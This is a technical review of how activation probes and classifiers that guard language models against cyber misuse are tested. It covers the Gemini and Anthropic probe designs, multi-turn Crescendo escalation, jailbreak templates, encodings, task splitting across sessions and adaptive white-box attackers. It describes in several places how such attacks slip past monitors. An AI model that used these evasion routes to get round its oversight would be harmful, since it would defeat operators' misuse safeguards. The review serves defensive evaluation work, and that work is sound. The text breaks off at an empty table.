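That ratio depends on the comparison. Choosing a seed gained 0.8 points on average across designs, which makes architecture about five times as important. The ratio also comes from comparing the best design with a simple linear probe. Among the four designs with the lowest errors, median-seed errors ranged from 2.7% to 3.1%, and choosing a good seed gained up to 0.6 points. Choosing the architecture first is sound advice, but among good architectures, the choice of seed can matter as much as the choice of design.

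### Scoring an answer as the model generates it

Anthropic's probe can stop an answer at any point, so the answer's effective score is the highest score the probe gives it. Longer answers, like longer prompts, are therefore more likely to trigger a false alarm.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. A standard loss applied to every token trains the probe to score the introduction as harmful in one case and benign in the other, so its prediction for those tokens moves towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to prevent this and to reduce false alarms from stray tokens.

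They average the raw scores z over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

They then weight the loss at each position by how strongly the probe predicts harm there:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

Here BCE is the cross-entropy penalty from the first section, y is the label of the whole exchange, and τ controls how much more weight higher scores get. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

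An exchange with just two positions might have a harmless opening where z̄ = −3 and a later passage where z̄ = +3. If the label is harmful, the cross-entropy loss is 3.05 at the opening and 0.05 at the later passage. A plain average would be 1.55 and would push the probe to raise its score for the opening. The softmax weights are about 0.002 and 0.998, which reduces the loss to 0.06, so the probe can score the opening as harmless almost without penalty. If the label is benign, the high score at the later passage is wrong, and the weighted loss is 3.04 instead of 1.55. The weighting therefore adds little loss for low scores before harm appears but a large loss for confident false alarms, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer.

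In use, the system replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the moving average, which leaves a small mismatch between training and use.

The probe also reads every layer, whereas the Gemini probes read one. For each token, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and applies a single set of linear weights, which makes the activations harder to store. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads one layer, because that speeds up experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe reads all layers, found it faster to recompute activations during training than to move so much data.

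They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not contributed to the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe with all layers, smoothing and the weighted loss had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Using fewer layers always increased this rate. Removing either smoothing or the weighting also increased it, and removing both gave the worst result. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also did worse.

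Two other loss functions, which used the highest probability so far as the prediction for the whole exchange, also did worse. One likely reason is that a maximum passes the training signal through only one token at a time, so the probe learns little from the rest of the text.

These ablations are good evidence for the design under the conditions tested. The researchers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe would handle the million-token prompts in the Gemini study. The attack success rate may also be somewhat too low, because a flag anywhere in the answer counted as a successful defence, even if the model had already given harmful details. Kramár and colleagues say they did not test all-layer probes, so it is still unclear whether reading more layers would help with cyber misuse.

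### Choosing where to read

A probe can also improve if the model processes an extra instruction before the probe reads the model's activations. David and Fomin followed the user's message with an instruction asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then removed the instruction from the model's stored state, so it had no effect on the answer. The instruction is only 29 tokens long, and the model doesn't have to process the user's message again.

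In leave-one-dataset-out tests on nine datasets of malicious prompts, the average AUROC of a linear probe that read one position rose by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B, where the original probe was already close to the maximum. An instruction to sort the message into classes named only A and B helped about as much, raising AUROC by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Asking for a classification seems to matter more for AUROC than saying what the classes mean.

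The choice of labels mattered much more at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On Llama, the instruction that named malicious and benign classes raised the average detection rate from 31% to 51%, while the A/B version lowered it to about 23%. On Gemma, the instruction with named classes raised it from 18% to 42%, and the A/B version raised it to 35%. A developer who compared the two instructions by AUROC alone would have seen almost no difference.

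The instruction also helped probes that pool over many tokens, though its wording seems to matter less for them. On one layer of Gemma, the AUROC of a probe that combines the highest-scoring tokens rose from 90.8 to 95.4 with an instruction naming the classes, and to 95.3 with an irrelevant fact about the ocean instead. Most of the gain therefore came from adding text, regardless of its content. David and Fomin used chat-style prompts but did not test multi-turn conversations, so a developer would have to check whether the gain holds there.

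Another option is to read the model's activations while it answers. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreak prompts often produce activations close to those of benign prompts, but that the activations drift towards those of harmful requests once the model starts to comply. A detector that reads only the request would miss this change.

TrajGuard uses 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to estimate the centre and spread of each group's activations in eight layers, without training a classifier. As the model writes, TrajGuard compares each new activation's distance from the two centres. The risk score rises as the activation gets further from the benign centre relative to the malicious one. TrajGuard drops extreme scores, smooths the rest over eight tokens, averages them across the layers and applies an exponential moving average. If the result stays above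 a threshold for three tokens in a row, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether to stop the answer.

Across 12 kinds of jailbreak and four models, the full system reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to 5%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 95% defence rate, but that figure also counts attacks that would have failed without any defence. Without the language model's judgement, the system wrongly flagged 18.4% of benign prompts, compared with 1.0% with it. The ablation doesn't include attack success for the activation detector alone, so it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from that detector.

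Waiting for the answer also lets the model produce some text before the system can react. Detection took an average of 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but about 86 for one that wraps the request in nested fiction. The four models were older and had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with full access to the model and the detector could keep the activations away from the harmful region.

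## Testing on conversations of several turns

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected misses 3.0% of attacks surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, but 26.3% of attacks that develop over a conversation. Multi-turn attacks must therefore be hard to detect for some reason other than length. A long prompt contains the complete harmful request, and a rule applied to short stretches of text can detect it. In a conversation, the intent may appear only near the end, and each message may be harmless on its own.

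Legitimate conversations about security develop in the same way. A user might ask how a network service works, then which weaknesses it has had, then how to check a particular server for them. An administrator or an intruder could ask all three questions, and the only sign of misuse may be a later remark that the server belongs to someone else. A probe that flags the third question will also flag administrators, but a probe that responds only to explicit statements will miss intruders who never make them.

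The activations in even a ten-token window can carry information from the first message, so the probe doesn't have to combine the messages itself. But this helps only if the guarded model represents the intent that builds up over the conversation in a form the probe has learned to recognise. A probe trained almost entirely on single requests, with only 41 multi-turn attacks in its training data, has had little chance to learn that form.

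### How the Gemini study tested escalation

Both multi-turn test sets in the Gemini study are synthetic. The attacks escalate until they are explicitly malicious, and the benign conversations develop similarly but never turn malicious. The same experts helped generate both sets, so a probe is less likely to tell them apart by writing style. For training, Kramár and colleagues built multi-turn examples by joining single-turn conversations.

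The attacks end with an explicitly malicious request, so a probe could catch many of them by recognising that request alone. Attackers who keep every message ambiguous would probably be harder to detect.

The table compares these conversations with short single requests. The last column is the average of the two multi-turn error rates. The study doesn't report this average.

| Classifier | Misses, single requests | Misses, multi-turn | False alarms, single hard negatives | False alarms, multi-turn | Multi-turn average |
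|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.8% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax aggregation | 8.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.6% | 26.3% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 35.9% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 19.6% |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 63.3% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 35.8% |
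| Linear, EMA | 11.4% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 40.4% |

The language models look much better suited to conversations than the probes if only misses are counted. Flash and the selected probe miss the same share of single requests, but the probe misses almost twice as many multi-turn attacks. The plain attention probe misses even more, and the linear mean probe misses nearly two-thirds.

### Reading misses and false alarms together

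Changing the aggregation rule mostly traded misses against false alarms. The linear probe with an exponential moving average has the lowest miss rate in the table, at 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flags three-quarters of the benign conversations, so an operator could hardly use it. The linear mean flags few benign conversations but also few attacks.

Averaging the two rates allows a fairer comparison between classifiers with different thresholds. A classifier that flags everything, or nothing, gets 50%. The average gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight.

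By this measure, Flash, Pro and the rolling probe with MultiMax aggregation score almost the same, and the selected probe is about two points behind. Kramár and colleagues describe large language models as inherently more robust to distribution shifts because of their generality. The averages only weakly support the claim that language models are clearly better at judging conversations, since Flash catches more attacks partly by flagging more conversations, whether or not they are attacks.

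The claim is better supported if we compare how much each classifier loses when it moves from single requests to conversations. On single requests, the corresponding average is 7.6% for the selected probe and 11.3% for Flash, so the probe loses about 11 points and Flash about 5. The language model loses less, but it does worse than the probe on single requests.

A low average on this test is not enough reason to choose a probe. The 20-head MultiMax probe has the lowest average in the study, 15.3%, but flags 82% of ordinary long texts. The threshold also matters. With the study's earlier error weights, the selected design wrongly flags 1.6% of benign conversations and misses 39.4% of attacks. Its average is then 20.5%, close to 18.9%, even though its miss rate is 13 points higher.

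The right balance also depends on how common attacks are. At the measured rates, if 10 of 1,000 security conversations were attacks, Flash would catch about 9 of them and flag 195 harmless conversations. The selected probe would catch about 7 and flag 114 harmless conversations. An operator could not reasonably block every conversation that either one flags, but an operator who sends flagged conversations for closer review might prefer either.

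### How certain the comparison is

The test sets are small. Judging from the published percentages, they contain 259 attacks and 61 benign conversations. The sum, 320, matches the number of multi-turn test items in the study's appendix, although the appendix lists them all as attacks.

With 61 benign conversations, one more false alarm adds 1.6 points to the rate. Flash flagged 12 and the selected probe 7, so their eight-point difference comes from five conversations. The 95% Wilson intervals are:

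| Classifier | Misses, out of 259 | 95% interval | False alarms, out of 61 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 10–18% | 12 | 12–31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 16–26% | 8 | 7–24% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax aggregation | 57 | 17–27% | 7 | 6–22% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 68 | 21–32% | 7 | 6–22% |

Flash's advantage in misses over the selected probe is too large to be plausibly due to chance in which conversations the test included. Its disadvantage in false alarms could be. For the averages, the standard error of each classifier's figure is

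SE = ½ √[m(1 − m)/259 + f(1 − f)/61]

where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. This gives 2.8 points for Flash and 2.5 for the selected probe. Treating the two as independent, the difference of 2.3 points has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Flash might be more than 9 points better or about 5 points worse. Both classifiers judged the same conversations, so a calculation from the individual verdicts would probably give a narrower interval. The published rates therefore neither establish that the language model is better overall nor show that the probe is as good.

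The study's error bars don't settle the question, because they apply to the weighted error over all nine test sets and, for probes, reflect only the randomness of training. They leave out the uncertainty from having so few benign conversations.

### How hidden states change over a conversation

A Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), suggests one reason why probes trained on single requests do badly. It examined Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's own answers. The researchers trained small neural-network probes on the answer tokens of 2,400 benign and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges. They used activations from either Llama 3 8B or a version with circuit breakers, a form of training that changes the model's activations on harmful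 content to interrupt the answer.

The researchers then kept the final harmful answer from successful Crescendo conversations fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they gave the model. As they added turns, the probes classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first extra turn. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request, the probes again classified more of the tokens as harmful.

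Two further tests help explain this. Putting the whole history into one user message made almost no difference, so the cause is the content of the history, not the markers that separate turns. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations but had little effect in others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message lacks an explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a benign region even when it finally gives a harmful answer.

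This matches the poor results of circuit breakers against Crescendo. An automated version of the attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the protected model, compared with 64.2% against the original. In earlier tests of circuit breakers, unfamiliar single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8%. The automated judges sometimes scored attempts differently from the researchers, so these rates are approximate, but the gap between the single-turn attacks and Crescendo is large.

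The probe experiment is much smaller, with only five hand-made conversations. The probes' accuracy of over 99% on single-turn data may also be inflated, because the researchers split the data by token, which allows tokens from one answer to appear in both the training and test sets. They also compared attacks with benign single exchanges, not benign conversations, so any long context might produce some of the shift. They acknowledge that the probes may be detecting some difference between the training data and Crescendo other than harmfulness.

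A study from Google DeepMind found that context can do more than weaken a signal. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted linear probes to Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They measured the separation with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. A positive margin means the probe tends to score the factual answer higher. After a few turns of conversation about the model's consciousness, the margin for questions on that topic became negative, so the probe tended to score the non-factual answer higher. Replaying a script written by another model had the same effect. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly stable.

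If a misuse probe's signal reversed in this way, changing the threshold would not help. Lampinen and colleagues included some examples in the training data that told the model to give opposite answers, but this did not prevent the reversal. However, they studied factuality and, in one simpler test, ethics, not cyber misuse. The signal for unrelated facts stayed stable, so a blunt harmful request might still be recognisable late in a conversation.

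A model's activations in an early turn can also help predict whether it will answer a harmful question later. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested Qwen 3 32B by asking it to play a role in the first turn and putting a harmful question to it in the second. The first turn's position along a direction that separates the model's usual assistant character from other roles correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (r = 0.39–0.52), accounting for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Whether the model will comply is a different question from whether the user intends harm. Roles as different as an angel and a demon lay at a similar distance from the assistant but led to different rates of harmful answers.

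*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes measuring how a model's activations change from one turn to the next, which it calls "activation velocity", and trains a detector on how this change develops over the conversation. The method targets privacy violations by software agents, where a series of harmless questions can together reveal protected information. A cyber-misuse probe could use the same signal, but it would still need to distinguish an attack from a legitimate investigation that moves towards the same topics.

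### Human-written attacks and real conversations

The Gemini results come from synthetic conversations, and detectors may behave differently with real ones. The most detailed recent test, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026), studied GradSafe, a related detector that uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its output. GradSafe adds a short word of agreement to a prompt, computes the gradient for that word, and compares its direction with the average direction for known harmful prompts.

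To apply this to conversations, the study scores windows of one or more consecutive user messages, without the model's answers, and keeps the highest score. It compares 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with two benign sets. One has 183 synthetic chats about topics such as cooking and travel, and the other has 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, sampled to match the jailbreaks in number of turns.

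With windows of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic chats but 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real conversations. The researchers found jailbreak templates in the WildChat sample and kept them, so some of the flagged conversations were not truly benign. But such cases can't explain a rate this high unless they make up most of the sample.

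The problem with the Gemini test is probably smaller than this contrast suggests. Its benign conversations are also synthetic, but unlike chats about cooking, they concern security and are designed to resemble attacks. Real users may still discuss security in ways that the test's 61 examples don't cover, and the threshold a probe needs for those conversations is unknown.

Adding context made GradSafe worse on Llama. The table gives the AUROC against the real conversations.

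| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Windows of three | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful automated Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline on human-written attacks to dilution, as harmless messages add gradients that point in other directions. Short windows also did better than the whole history in conversations with seven or more user messages, much as local windows do better on long prompts. On Qwen, however, all settings were close to chance, and the whole history did slightly better than any window.

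GradSafe's failure on the automated attacks is more serious. It scored their user messages no higher than real benign conversations when given one message at a time, and lower when given more context. The attacker model wrote formal, neutral questions without trying to evade GradSafe, and the harmful material appeared mainly in the guarded model's answers. These conversations averaged only about three user messages, which is further evidence that multi-turn attacks can be hard to detect even when they are short.

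Llama Guard 3, a text classifier that normally judges prompts or answers against a list of harms, had the same trouble. Given only the user's messages, it reached an AUROC of just 0.14 to 0.19 on the automated attacks. That is an unfair test of its intended use, but it shows that the problem also affects classifiers that don't read a model's internals. If the user's messages contain little evidence of misuse, no classifier that sees only those messages can do well.

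Other recent multi-turn tests are smaller. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) applied a biosecurity guard separately to each turn of 90 attack conversations. The guard had flagged 51.1% of them after the first turn and 97.8% by the third. The conversations came from three templates, and half of the attacks were already detectable at the start, which may partly explain why the guard seems to do much better than the Gemini probes. Cumulative rates also cannot fall as turns are added, whether they count detections or false alarms. If a guard wrongly flagged 5% of benign turns independently, it would flag about 19% of benign four-turn conversations at least once.

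*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) uses activations to detect agents leaking passwords and other credentials. Its multi-turn test has 50 synthetic conversations, and the paper describes the evidence as preliminary. Developers therefore don't yet have a large public test of misuse probes on human-written cyberattack conversations and equally realistic benign ones.

### What an input test leaves out

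Kramár and colleagues score conversations as inputs and do not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. This matters most for attacks in which the user's messages stay neutral and the model supplies the harmful details. Liu and colleagues found that activations can look benign at the end of a prompt and drift only as the model answers. Llama 2 7B's activations stayed in the benign range for more than 37 tokens on average, while Vicuna 7B's left it almost immediately. An exchange classifier has access to this later evidence.

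A single score for a complete conversation also doesn't show when the probe would have flagged it. A service would normally check again after each new user message, and an alarm at the final turn comes too late if an earlier answer has already helped the attacker. The score of a probe that keeps a maximum, such as the selected one, can't fall as the conversation grows, because later tokens don't change earlier activations. A conversation flagged at any turn is therefore still flagged at the end. The score of an attention or mean probe can fall when harmless text follows, so testing only complete conversations may undercount both the attacks it would catch and the false alarms it would raise at earlier turns.

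Attackers can also divide harmful work into small tasks that look harmless separately. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes conversations in which the assistant completes several such tasks before their combined purpose becomes clear, paired with versions in which it refuses at that point. A probe could in principle detect the pattern if all the tasks are in one conversation. But if the attacker starts a new session for each task or uses several accounts, the activations in one session contain no information about the other tasks. Detecting this kind of misuse requires a system that links activity across sessions, and the Gemini multi-turn test does not measure that ability.

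## Testing on known jailbreak templates

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) divides a typical jailbreak into a template, which sets up a context that seems to justify an answer, and a payload, which is the harmful request. Developers can put almost any payload into a published template, so they can build a static test without recruiting attackers.

Kramár and colleagues built their 17,108 jailbreak prompts using only publicly available methods. Their training data contained no jailbreak set, so the test measures whether a probe trained mainly on plain requests still detects such requests when they are rewritten as jailbreaks.

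### How much 17,108 prompts can show

The study's appendix lists 918 short attacks in the test set, but the published miss rates on short attacks fit a set of 431. With 431, each request appears about 40 times on average. If all the prompts were independent, the 95% interval around a miss rate of 2.4% would extend only about 0.2 points either way. But a probe that recognises a request in one template will often recognise it in another. If m prompts share each request and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the miss rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

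D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 40 and an assumed correlation of 0.5, D is 20.5. The 17,108 prompts then carry as much information as about 835 independent ones, and the interval extends about 1 point either way.

The prompts also share templates. If the list has about 40 templates and one of them always defeated the probe, the miss rate would be 2.5% even if the probe caught every other prompt. Attackers would only need to find that one template. Kramár and colleagues don't report misses by template, so their average can't rule this out.

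Some test sets cover too few requests. *Beyond AUROC* describes a released attack set in which the prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in an added suffix. To test whether detectors behave the same way on other requests, the study combined the attack with 850 different requests. It also tested those requests without the suffix, which helps separate the effect of the suffix from that of the request.

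### Results for the Gemini classifiers

The table shows miss rates on plain requests and on requests placed in jailbreak templates. The last column gives the template results under the study's earlier error weights, which favour fewer false alarms.

| Classifier | Plain requests | Templates | Templates, earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
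| Attention | 10.0% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.7% | 11.3% | 47.3% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.3% | 42.3% | 51.5% |
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 89.1% |

The probes differ by only about five points on plain requests, but by 68 points on templates. The linear mean probably fails because the template's harmless tokens dilute its score. The moving average avoids this but raises many more false alarms on other test sets.

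The AlphaEvolve designs are much less reliable here than their overall scores suggest. The early design's weighted error is 2.87%, close to the selected probe's 2.64%, but it misses 42% of the templated requests. The final design does almost as well as the language models, but its miss rate rises from 11% to 47% when the error weights change. According to the paper's main text, the search that produced these designs did not use jailbreaks as feedback, so it would not have penalised a design for handling them badly.

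Small differences between probes mean little in this test. The attention probe misses fewer templated requests under the earlier weights, even though those weights favour a higher threshold and nearly double its misses on plain requests. Raising a trained probe's threshold can't reduce its misses, so the researchers must have selected a different training run.

### Why templates might make a request easier to catch

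The selected probe misses 8.6% of plain harmful requests but only 2.4% (about 410) of the 17,108 prompts that use jailbreak templates, which are meant to hide the harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Pro also does better on templated requests, while Flash does about equally well on both.

One possible explanation is that jailbreak templates leave traces in the activations that the probe treats as signs of harm. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found consistent differences between models' internal states on jailbreak and benign prompts. A defence that used these differences to bypass susceptible layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. The Gemini probes were not trained on a jailbreak set, so any trace they detect would have to resemble something in plain attacks. For example, the guarded model might represent an attempt to get around its rules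 in much the same way as a harmful request.

A classifier can be right to treat a jailbreak template as a sign of misuse. A question about a security weakness might come from a defender, but a defender has little reason to put it in a jailbreak template. Pro may catch more templated requests because the template makes the user's intent clearer.

The other explanation is that text added after a harmful request may give the probe more chances to detect it, because the activations of later tokens can still reflect the request. One more independent chance with the same miss rate would reduce the overall miss rate from 8.6% to 0.7% (0.086²), so extra chances could explain a rate of 2.4% even if they were far from independent.

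Random high scores on the text a template adds are a less likely cause. The selected probe flags only 1.2% of benign prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, and a template is far shorter. However, those prompts are mostly code, and jailbreak text might produce high scores more often.

Neither explanation accounts for the early AlphaEvolve design, which takes maxima over the text and still misses 42% of the templated requests. If some of its head weights are negative, a high value anywhere in the template could lower the score, but Kramár and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

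### Benign requests in the same templates

A developer can test the two explanations by putting benign requests into the same templates. If the probe detects the templates themselves, it will flag many of these prompts. If the added text only gives it more chances to detect a harmful request, it will flag only slightly more benign requests than it does without the templates. Benign questions about security would make the best test, because the selected probe already flags 6.7% of the short hard negatives. None of the Gemini test sets contains benign requests in jailbreak templates.

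In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a different kind of detector. They inserted three learned vectors before the user's message and measured Llama 3.1 8B's attention to them, meaning how strongly it drew on them when processing the end of the prompt. A small classifier turned these measurements into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. They tested the detector on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, each with and without a jailbreak wrapper.

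Let μ be the average score, with H and B for harmful and benign requests, and W and P for wrapped and plain ones. Luo and colleagues report the average effect of wrapping and the difference between its effects on harmful and benign requests:

½[(μ_HW − μ_HP) + (μ_BW − μ_BP)] = −0.094

(μ_HW − μ_HP) − (μ_BW − μ_BP) = −0.257

Solving the two equations shows that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03. The AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Wrapping made harmful requests look safer to this detector, so it was not simply recognising the wrappers.

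Results were very different for encodings, which replace the text with a code. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded both harmful and harmless requests, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. A simple measure of character variety that used no language model scored above 0.99 when only the harmful requests were encoded. A classifier can therefore do well on encoded attacks without detecting harmful content.

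Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the detector. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that standard linear probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like prompt injections. Those probes were trained on injections, so they had more opportunity to learn the format than the Gemini probes had to learn jailbreak templates. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), by contrast, probes that read only the last token of the prompt caught most plain harmful requests but missed a substantial fraction of the same requests in templates. The Gemini probes read every token, which may help them detect requests that leave little trace in the last one.

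It is therefore still unknown how much template recognition contributes to the Gemini results. Public data are suitable for studying the question on other models. WildJailbreak contains 78,710 prompts that look like jailbreaks but have no harmful intent, according to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025). *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) puts different requests in the same framing, and one example is a request in a fictional setting for advice on how to avoid drunk driving. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes measuring probes' false-alarm rate on benign prompts under matched conditions, among other checks.

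### Whether the jailbreak would have worked

Many published jailbreaks fail against a given model because it refuses or misunderstands the request. Kramár and colleagues describe checking whether their red-team rewrites would have drawn a harmful answer from Gemini, but they do not describe such a check for the templated prompts. The 2.4% miss rate therefore covers an unknown mixture of working and failed jailbreaks.

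This matters if the probe's misses are concentrated among the jailbreaks that work. Suppose one prompt in ten, or 1,711 prompts, would have drawn a harmful answer. The selected probe would then have missed between 0% and 24% of the working attacks, depending on how many of its roughly 410 misses were among those prompts.

Luo and colleagues found that the filter missed working attacks more often than failed ones. Llama gave harmful answers to 27 of the 100 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, up from 5 of the plain ones. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of benign prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that failed but only 4 of the 27 that worked. A static test that counted every prompt would give a miss rate of 65%, but the rate for working attacks was 85%.

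The finding rests on few successful attacks and on automated judgements of harm. On Mistral, the score ranked successful and failed attacks about equally. Seven stronger kinds of attack on Llama gave a similar overall pattern, but all the study's comparisons use the same pool of 200 requests. Luo and colleagues estimate that their 23 combinations of model, attack and judge are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent results. There is no evidence yet that the Gemini probes behave the same way, but the result is a good reason to check the answers.

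### Anthropic's replay of human attacks

Anthropic's static test consists of the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges on which Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe designs. The red-teamers developed the attacks themselves, and all of their work was excluded from the training data. This split is stricter than excluding individual prompts, because one person may reuse a method many times. But different people can use the same method, so the test may still include methods that also appear in the training data.

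This test includes the model's answers, unlike the Gemini template test. A language model graded them against a list of the information a harmful answer would contain, and further filters removed refusals.

Every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, the attack success rate against the all-layer probe was about 1.4%. The probe did better than a very small language model trained as a classifier, and almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. If the rate is a share of all the exchanges, about 100 attacks got past the probe. The paper doesn't give the number of exchanges with harmful answers, so the success rate among those alone could be higher.

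The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did, even though Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds to give equal refusal rates on general conversations. If they had instead matched false-alarm rates on benign science, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and might have missed more attacks. They don't publish the rates on scientific requests, so readers can't estimate how much of the probe's apparent parity with the Haiku classifier would remain.

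### What a static score can certify

A static test is most useful for detecting regressions. A developer can rerun the same prompts whenever the guarded model, the probe or the threshold changes, and a rise in misses shows that the new version has lost protection against attacks the old one caught. The jump from 11% to 47% for the final AlphaEvolve design is the kind of change such a test should reveal. The developer can also check which requests and templates the new version misses.

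A low score does not show that the detector will stop an unlisted attack, or even a modified version of a listed one. The selected Gemini probe misses 2.4% of templated requests but 42% of the red-team rewrites. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. Repeated use can also make a static test less informative, because developers may start to choose designs that happen to do well on it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to this kind of overfitting, and they recommend adding regular human red teaming.

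## Testing against attackers who adapt

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adapting to the detector from adapting to the guarded model. It calls an attack adaptive if the attacker queries some version of the detector while building the attack and uses its score or verdict to write or choose prompts. An attacker who only rewords a request when the model refuses is non-adaptive in this sense, no matter how many attempts they make.

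### What attackers know and what they learn

Adaptive attackers differ in their access to the detector. A no-box attacker knows how the detector works but can't query it, so they build a similar one, called a surrogate, and practise on that. A black-box attacker can query the real detector. A white-box attacker has full access to it, including its weights. Aremu and colleagues test only no-box attackers.

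How a service responds to a flag partly determines which kind of attacker it faces. If a flag only alerts the provider's staff, users learn nothing from it, but if it blocks the answer, any user can find out which prompts get through. Users then have black-box access to the classifier, with a yes-or-no reply to each prompt.

White-box attackers, who have access to the internals of the model and the probe, are the most dangerous. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) cites earlier research in which such attackers reliably hid unsafe content from probes. Outsiders are unlikely to get this access to the probes that guard Gemini or Claude, but anyone can have it if a developer publishes a probe for an open model.

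The tests in this section also differ in what counts as a success for the attacker.

| Test | Feedback from the detector | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini rewrites | none while writing a prompt | the detector does not flag the prompt |
| Gemini repeated attacks | whether the monitor fired on each attempt | the monitor does not fire, and the answer is at least as harmful as that of a model without safety training |
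| Blandfort and Graham | success or failure of each attempt, with brief reasons | the probe misclassifies a conversation, according to a language-model judge |
| Anthropic's bounty programme | the guarded system's replies | one method draws detailed answers to at least six of eight questions |
| Aremu and colleagues | verdicts from a surrogate only | the model gives a harmful answer that the detector does not flag |

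A detector is easier to fool when the prompt doesn't also have to work on the model it guards. Disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. A test that counted only evasion would miss the loss and the difference between the two disguises. The researchers expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

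### The Gemini rewrites

The Gemini red-team set contains 431 of the narrative rewrites that Gemini 2.5 Pro made from short attacks.

| Classifier | Plain requests missed | Rewrites missed | Number missed | 95% interval for rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
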